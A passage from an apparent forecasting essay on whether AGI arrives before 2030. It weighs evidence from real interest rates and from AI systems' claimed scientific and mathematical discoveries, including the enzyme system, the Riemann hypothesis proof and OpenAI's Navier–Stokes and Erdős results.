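Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year should be willing to borrow at any rate below 100%, because half the time no one will be left to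 repay the loan.

AI that makes everyone rich and AI that kills everyone should both push interest rates up. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices because extinction would make shares worthless, while growth might raise or lower their price.

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The three economists calculated how much higher it should have been if investors expected transformative AI, which they defined as causing either growth of 30% a year or human extinction. A 50% chance by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards, would have added 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or investors were making an enormous mistake, which anyone who knew better could profit from.

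*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made the point more strongly, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". But a one-year rate is a poor choice for this argument, because it depends on what people expect over the next year. It could be low even if everyone were certain of AGI in ten years.

Two limits apply even if the theory is right. First, AGI and transformative AI are different events, so a system that could do any intellectual task might arrive in 2029 without growth coming near 30%. Second, Basil Halperin said in a March 2026 interview (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026) that even 5% growth, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect from interest rates. He thinks rates rule out only the extreme scenario on a short horizon.

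The other limit is that the large numbers come from assuming even odds of transformative AI within five or ten years. A rough calculation with a 20% chance by the end of 2029 and no chance afterwards, but otherwise the same assumptions, gives a much smaller effect. Transformative AI would leave a bond's owner either dead or already very rich, so any later payments would be worth almost nothing to them. A 30-year bond should therefore lose about 20% of its value, equivalent to only 0.7 percentage points of extra interest a year. A ten-year bond should pay roughly 2 points more. Anyone who gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2029 would presumably also give it some chance in the 2030s, which would raise both figures.

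#### Would investors act on it?

Wyeth's critics mostly doubted that investors' behavior would show whether AGI was near. One commenter argued that the institutions large enough to move prices were mostly not thinking about AGI timelines. The commenter said the investment firm Bridgewater would be doing basically the same things whether AGI was five, ten or twenty years away, so its inaction was little evidence either way. Wyeth replied that he considered neither interest rates nor the METR trend reliable, and had mentioned rates only as an example of a reasonable baseline.

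*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a direct reply to the three economists, goes further and argues that even an investor who expects AGI soon has no good way to profit from it, because the bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings are trivial. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices already reflect all public information.) The sensible response is to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. A comment under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that nobody would pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% just to tell a client whether to spend their savings.

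Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that an investor can profit if other investors change their minds before AI transforms the economy, because rates would then rise. Only a very sudden transformation would rule this out. That is a fair answer, but it makes the trade partly a bet on when others will come to believe in AGI. An investor could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2029 and still avoid the trade, expecting everyone else to notice only that year.

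#### What later studies found

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of the argument, added evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. It used data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. None of these countries had faced anything like growth of 30% a year, so the evidence covers only ordinary changes in growth.

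Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how US government bond yields, the returns that buyers of the bonds earn, moved after Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They used 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier.

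This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule would predict. In the simplest model, it would mean that good news about AI led investors to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless wealth. Andrews and Farboodi describe several other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell which explanation is right. Thirty releases is a small sample, though the pattern held when they removed up to three releases at a time and when they controlled for other economic news.

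If the result holds, it weakens both sides of the earlier argument. Bond investors apparently respond to AI progress, contrary to the claim that they ignore it. But if good news about AI lowers rates, low rates are not evidence that investors doubt AGI.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built a theoretical model in which AI that automates most human labour could push the safe interest rate close to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. These figures come from the abstract of his paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that, in the model, wealth moves to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality but thought it would only make rates rise less, because the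 rich have the most influence on markets. They and Maresca therefore disagree about whose expectations determine the price of a government bond.

#### What rates have done since

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since 2022. The ten-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of that year, and EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) put it at 2.91% on 2 December 2026. Ten-year inflation-linked US bonds sold at a real yield of 2.903% in November, the highest since July 2002 according to the German market report *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). Thirty-year bonds sold at 2.973% at an August auction, the highest in nearly 25 years according to TIPSWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

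Rates at both maturities have therefore risen by about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points, far below the 13 points that went with even odds by 2027. But Chow and colleagues' model associates a 1.1-point rise in the 30-year rate with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so judging by size alone, the actual rise could reflect a modest belief in AGI.

The rise in real yields has plenty of other possible explanations. Econbrowser's *Real Yields Surging* (2026) reported that by July, ten-year real yields had risen 0.69 percentage points and 30-year real yields 0.55 points since the start of the war between the United States and Iran. TIPSWatch attributed most of the year's increase to an inflation shock. The investors and analysts in Robertson (2026), *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, pointed to heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies. Firms such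 as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

Borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates because lenders want a higher return for buying so many bonds. This rise has little to do with when, or whether, AGI arrives, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for the sign that Chow and colleagues described.

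The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI has caused any of the rise in long-term yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he looked at a week in November when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, they should have dropped that week. They did not, and he blames government deficits instead. One week is weak evidence, especially just after an election, when investors had other reasons to revise their views about public finances.

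A forecaster could count the absence of very high real interest rates, well beyond what war and borrowing explain, as evidence against AGI before 2030. But early AGI would produce such rates only if it were going to bring explosive growth or a serious risk of extinction, investors already saw this coming, and their response raised rates instead of lowering them. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the sign would appear in only one in eight worlds with early AGI. Even if it never appeared in worlds without early AGI, its absence would lower a 20% forecast of early AGI only to about 18%. Investors read the same benchmark scores and company announcements as everyone else, so a forecaster who has already taken those into account should lower the forecast by less.

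## What counts as a new discovery by an AI system

Wyeth claimed in February 2025 that language models had never done anything important. He meant that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and written nothing people would want to read even a year later. He added that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", in a passage Demski quoted when asking for counterexamples.

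Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo who works on the mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence. He accepted that models can solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods. But he thought they could not do the kind of thinking that produces new concepts, because of the way they are built. If he was right, a forecaster can learn little about AGI from rising test scores, since AGI in his sense has to invent.

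Demski found it plausible that models already had such insights. He suspected that a model trained on enormous amounts of text forms a picture of the world from scattered clues, and that parts of this picture appear in no single document. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Demski conceded that the set-up was artificial, because people already knew the answer. But Wyeth's view seemed to imply that models had never had a genuine insight, so Demski thought even one would be significant evidence that models might soon have them more reliably.

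One clear case of a model having an insight would refute the claim that models have none. It would be much weaker evidence that AGI is coming before 2030, because that depends on how often models have insights. Another participant in the discussion noted that a model could occasionally be right by chance, and asked whether one could produce and recognise insights by itself at the rate of a human scientist. Mathematical results since 2025 have made what Wyeth wrote about theorems out of date, so the rate is now more useful to debate.

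### Five criteria

Most of the arguments over particular examples come down to five requirements:

- The idea was not already available to the model, either in its training data or in what its users told it.
- People cared about the problem before the model solved it.
- Someone independent checked the result.
- The model supplied the idea, and did more than search through options that people had laid out or write up their conclusions.
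- Whoever reports the success also counts the failures.

An idea can be new even if all its parts are old. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) scores research ideas from 1 to 5. A new combination of known approaches can get a 3, and an idea that may open up new research directions gets a 5. The data also suggest that experts often disagree about novelty. Of 6,410 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, Schopf and Färber kept only the 3,535 whose novelty ratings differed by no more than one point. Some of the other papers' ratings may have differed for another reason, because reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately and a paper can be stronger on one. The conference also had reviewers rate "novelty and significance" together, although a result can easily have one without the other.

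RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can chain a few known facts together and get a correct result that nobody has written down. Finding a result that matters is much harder, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. Asking whether people cared about a problem before it was solved avoids some of the argument. Wyeth used a rule of this kind when another forum member asked whether spotting errors in private computer code would count. He said it would not, but that a proof of any open conjecture would, unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

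Independent checking is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can verify a sufficiently precise proof. It is harder in biology, where a model can propose hundreds of treatments in the time it takes a laboratory to test one. One example people offered Demski came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who was very impressed by an idea for cancer treatment from OpenAI's o1-pro. Commenters noted that he was an enthusiast with early access to OpenAI's models, and asked whether the suggestion had worked.

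The line between an idea and a search is less clear. RAND distinguishes conceptual discoveries from computational ones. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, earned its creators a Nobel Prize for progress on an extremely hard but well-understood computational problem. When August Kekulé realised that benzene is a ring, he gave other chemists a concept they could understand and build on. Wyeth was asking for a discovery like Kekulé's.

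Failures matter because a success means little unless the number of attempts is known. Suppose one AI system solves one research problem in ten and another solves one in a thousand. Over ten problems, the better system has a 65% chance of at least one success and the worse system has a 1% chance, so a success is about 65 times as likely with the better system. Over a thousand problems, the better system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the worse one also has a 63% chance. The ratio is then only 1.6, so a report of one success is weak evidence that the system is the better one.

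### The early examples

Four of the examples discussed under Demski's question, and a later one from Anthropic, meet these criteria to very different degrees. Besides the chemist with the stuck synthesis, they are:

- FunSearch, a DeepMind system that found a record-breaking mathematical object
- Google's AI co-scientist, which proposed a hypothesis that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had already reached
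- a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who used language models heavily
- Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system

| Case | Not already available | People cared beforehand | Independently checked | Model supplied the idea | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist's synthesis | Probably | One chemist did | No | Yes, if the story is true | No |
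| FunSearch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| AI co-scientist | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| Ghrist, Gould and Lopez | Disputed | Doubtful | By the authors | Partly | No |
| Enzyme system | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly |

The chemist's story offers good evidence of novelty, because he kept searching after he had the answer and found no trace of it. But it is a rumour about one success, and people don't pass on stories about model suggestions that ruined a batch.

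FunSearch is almost the reverse. The evidence for its result is excellent, but the result may not involve much of an idea. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in the eight-dimensional grid, which has 6,561 points in total. Anyone can check this by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, working out which third point would complete the line, and confirming that it is not in the set.

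The language model wrote millions of programs for constructing cap sets as part of an evolutionary search, and a few of them produced the 512-point set. A commenter under Demski's question thought the problem was not hugely important, but that people had been interested in it before. It was also not especially easy, since researchers who tried other models and search methods had trouble reproducing the result. The same commenter had used models to write programs that solved long-open problems in combinatorial design, but claimed less for those results because people could probably have solved them by tuning existing methods. A sceptic objected to this type of example altogether, arguing that the model only generates programs and that DeepMind could not just leave the system running and collect more theorems.

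FunSearch shows that a language model can write useful variations on a program when a computer can score each one. This is evidence of ability, but it gives a forecaster who doubts that AI can do research without automatic scoring little reason to change their mind.

Google's AI co-scientist gave Penadés's team five hypotheses, one of which matched a conclusion the team had reached but not published. The main problem with counting this as a new discovery is that the team had published a related finding and supplied it to the system, as a commenter later found. The team had also chosen a problem it knew had a satisfying answer, which scientists can't normally do. An earlier, less damaging objection from a commenter was that someone who already knows the answer will probably recognise it in a long enough list. Another commenter replied that this isn't generally true, since a model is unlikely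 to guess the answer to a hard problem, even if the answer is easy to verify. Five is also a short list, unless someone picked them from a much longer one.

Ghrist, Gould and Lopez wrote in an appendix to their paper that AI models had contributed an interesting conjecture and a proof that was clearer and more elegant than their own, which the models had not seen. The models also wrote many proofs that were plainly wrong, and the authors picked out the good one. A sceptic replied that nothing disqualified the example but that it was slight evidence, noting that people had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. The example would have been more convincing if mathematicians who worked this way had started to outcompete those who worked alone.

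### Anthropic's enzyme system

The dispute over Anthropic's announcement involves four of the five criteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude made the discovery autonomously, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, first attracted attention as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, so a new pattern of the same kind is worth investigating.

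Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents worked for roughly 21 hours and examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They picked out about 3,500 candidates, cut these to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent was reading raw DNA when it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The system it reported consists of an enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of repeats. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

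Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that this was more than a search. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities outside them. Human experts catch these oddities by eye, but they can't read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude doing this part of the expert's work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London agreed that it was a real shift for an AI to use its own judgement about what was interesting, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

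A 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in one jumbo phage, along with an adjacent stretch of non-coding DNA, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* (2026). The new part was recognising the repeats, connecting them with the partner gene and treating all three as a family of systems.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had already done this too. He told The New York Times that he had come across the enzymes in 2022 and noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement (the report also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). His group had not published, but a bioengineer in California confirmed that many people in the field knew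 of the systems. Mestre had used Claude throughout the work and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

If Mestre is right about the dates, his group made the discovery first. For a forecaster, it matters more whether Claude reached the result without having seen it. A model that independently finds what a specialist group took years to work out has shown the same ability no matter who was first, but the result would show very little if the group's work had somehow reached the model. Mestre says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He told CNN, in comments that Scripps News published, that he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than the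 word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The exact prompts would help show how much direction Claude had, but Anthropic's report did not describe them, according to The Irish Times. The company could also rerun the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. If that model also found them, this would rule out a leak from his conversations about them, though a failure might only mean that the older model was less capable.

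In Anthropic's own experiments, the repeats produced a series of distinct short RNAs. No independent reviewers had assessed the report when Anthropic published it. The best outside support comes from Mestre, who complains that his group found essentially the same thing. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Sudre warned that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

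A month earlier, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) had reported that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. This report was more informative than the enzyme announcement because it showed a repeatable ability with a known failure rate, which a single find could not establish. But people had specified exactly what the proteins should do, so the result is further from the conceptual insight Wyeth had in mind.

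### Shared credit

A commenter who defended the Ghrist paper questioned whether anyone should expect an insight to come wholly from the model. The commenter argued that mathematicians looking for a new idea often use something close to trial and error. They might think of five half-formed generalisations, reject four, find that the last one fails too, and notice a useful trick along the way. If a model supplies the half-formed ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, they share work that one mathematician used to do alone, and both deserve some credit for the result.

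How people assign credit for discoveries affects their forecasts. Those who give humans all the credit until models can do everything will see a sudden jump where progress was gradual. Suppose a research project has ten steps and models learn to do one more each year. These people would see no progress for nine years, then a complete AI scientist in the tenth.

The commenter is right that an all-or-nothing rule throws away useful warning. However, dividing the credit among the steps does not give a forecaster a date, because the steps are not equally hard. Models might learn seven of them quickly and take decades to learn the other three. One researcher in the discussion rarely got useful insights from models, and only after doing 90% of the work of setting up the problem. Picking out the good ideas may be another hard step. When Schopf and Färber had leading models judge the novelty of research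 ideas, the models gave reasons much like the human reviewers' but often gave different scores.

A forecaster could track the division of labour between people and AI by recording who chose the problem, who proposed the approach, who rejected the failures and who checked the answer. In the Ghrist paper, the model proposed approaches and the authors rejected the ones that failed. In the enzyme search, according to Anthropic, people chose the general area and agents rejected most of the failures, which is a change even if the discovery turns out to be minor.

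### Rediscovering relativity and inventing Go

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed two much stricter tests. Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast how people would know that AGI had arrived, and what its "move 37" might be. (Move 37 was a surprising and very strong move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.) Hassabis suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it could come up with special and general relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and 1915. The other test he suggested was whether a system could invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, which is much harder than finding a new move in it.

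The relativity test would meet most of the five criteria. The cut-off keeps the answer out of the training data, physicists cared about the problem, and they know what a correct answer looks like. Researchers could also run the test hundreds of times and count the failures. The test would directly measure an AI system's ability to make discoveries, although it would produce no new physics.

Running the test fairly would be difficult. Modern editions of old books could introduce later knowledge into the training data, and the people writing the prompts know which puzzles Einstein found important, so they might steer the system, as Penadés's team may have done. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than developers use to train a modern model, and the system might fail for lack of data.

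The Go test has no existing answer that a system could have seen beforehand, but experts have not agreed on how to judge the result. They could measure how many levels of skill separate a beginner from the best player of a new game. It is harder to establish by 2029 whether the game is beautiful or whether people would still want to play it after a century.

Hassabis would want a system to pass several tests of this kind, and would also check that it had no gaps elsewhere. He meant these tests to show whether AGI had already arrived, so a system's failure in 2026 is only weak evidence that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2029.

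## AI results in mathematics and science since 2025

AI systems have proved many open conjectures, and Wyeth had agreed that such proofs would count as discoveries. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the biggest open question in mathematics. AI systems have made far fewer discoveries in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

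### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the important AI proofs of 2026 come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing out mathematical arguments in full logical detail. A small part of the software, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and basic axioms. It applies fixed rules and works nothing like a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

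A Lean check confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written in code, so people still have to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. The check also can't show whether a result is new or how much of it came from the model. It helps with only one of the five criteria for a discovery, independent checking.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1896 mathematicians proved a formula for roughly how many prime numbers lie below any given number, but the true count strays above and below it. Bernhard Riemann had shown in 1859 that the size of these deviations depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. A complex number has two parts and can be plotted as a point on a plane. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero lies on the vertical line where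 the first part equals one half. If he was right, the deviations are as small as they can be. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many. Many published results assume it is true, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note and no conventional paper. Volunteers checked it over the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently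 written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

The result is therefore about as certain as a proof that nobody has read in full can be. It is strong evidence of what an expert and Claude can do together, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which suggests that he contributed more at earlier stages. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

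On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that took a completely different route. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, so the AI-assisted proof need not imply an ability far beyond that of the best human mathematicians. The speed is still remarkable, because in August an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis.

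### Two more prize problems

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI had announced a solution to another on 8 September, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

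OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people steered the work. Researchers had an internal model work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. They told groups of agents to prove or disprove different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. When one group settled a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to it from the other problems. They later collected the most useful insights from each group and shared them among the groups.

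The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

People had also done much of the mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a flow that develops a singularity. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, but the prize rules require a smooth one. The AI system overcame this last obstacle. The mathematician Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes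 to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Mathematicians generally believe the proof. However, a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no computer has checked the proof in the paper, which mathematicians have been struggling to read.

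A second complication is that the solution uses an outside force. The official problem allows this, but many experts had in mind a fluid with no such force, and Scientific American reported that some might see the solution as a loophole. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a singularity with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step. The Clay Institute says the original problem has "apparently been settled", but it won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been in print for two years.

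How independently OpenAI's model worked is also uncertain. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's tools for their research on fluids, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had drawn on that research. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It first added that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, but it has also said that an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, even through training. As with the enzyme system, outsiders cannot check this.

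In October OpenAI announced a solution to half of a third prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. A full solution requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model proved the first part. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. The members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

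Here too the model extended a human programme, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He guesses that the second part is far off because it has no comparable groundwork. If Witten is right, these models are very good at finishing what people have started, and a forecaster should watch for success on problems that nobody has left a plan for.

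### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is less spectacular but in some ways more informative, because it includes an estimate of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most manuscripts took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

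That is about nine groups of published results per hundred problems. A system that solved only one research problem in a thousand would have solved about four, so luck and selective reporting can't explain the release unless nearly all the proofs are wrong. If half the proofs failed, the rate would still be close to 5%. But the rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and the company did not release its prompts or the computing cost of each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

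About 42% of the collection's main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. These corrections came from an internal audit in the first days, so they are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

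Experts have studied AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis closely and think highly of it. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of the techniques involved.

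This was one of the exceptions to OpenAI's standard three-hour procedure, and people edited the text to make it readable. It is therefore better evidence of what the model can do with extra effort than of what it does routinely.

In the release, OpenAI also claims to have solved other famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cautioned at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed the solutions and that reviews of major results can take years. Later in October, OpenAI published two more claimed results for experts to examine. It said it had proved, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about the smallest region in which a needle can turn, and had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how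 fast algorithms can be.

### Erdős problems and other earlier results

The run of major results began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a line gives n − 1 such pairs. Grids do slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed ε > 0, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed this limit.

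In August, OpenAI used an early version of GPT-6 Astra to solve ten problems, including two more from Erdős, whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean versions. The Lean files have no gaps, according to Quartz (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that each solution cost less than $2,000 and noted that the company had not said how many attempts had failed.

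Anthropic reported failures more fully for another result that month. Its unreleased model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also produced a formal proof. According to Scientific American, Claude first tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 other copies of itself checking them, while people offered little beyond encouragement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no path from these methods to the full hypothesis. The November proof doesn't show that he was wrong, since it may use quite different methods.

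AI has also found a mathematical object that experts had reason to think impossible. According to Quanta Magazine, people had struggled to find it, arguably because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it could not exist. Mathematicians now think that paper is wrong. This is some evidence against the view that models only repeat or extend what the literature contains.

The evidence from 2025 is weaker. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. Anyone can check the new method with algebra, but AlphaEvolve relies on automatic scoring, as FunSearch did, so its result has much the same limits as FunSearch's.

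In October 2025, an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was a useful literature search, but anyone who counted it as ten discoveries would have raised their forecast of AGI before 2030 without good reason.

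### Benchmarks of solved problems

AI systems have also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The problems are extremely difficult, but solving them is weaker evidence than a new proof. Somebody had already solved each one, so it was known to be solvable with existing methods. A program marks the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by a good guess or an incomplete argument. The problems also need answers that a program can check, which rules out much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding what to prove.

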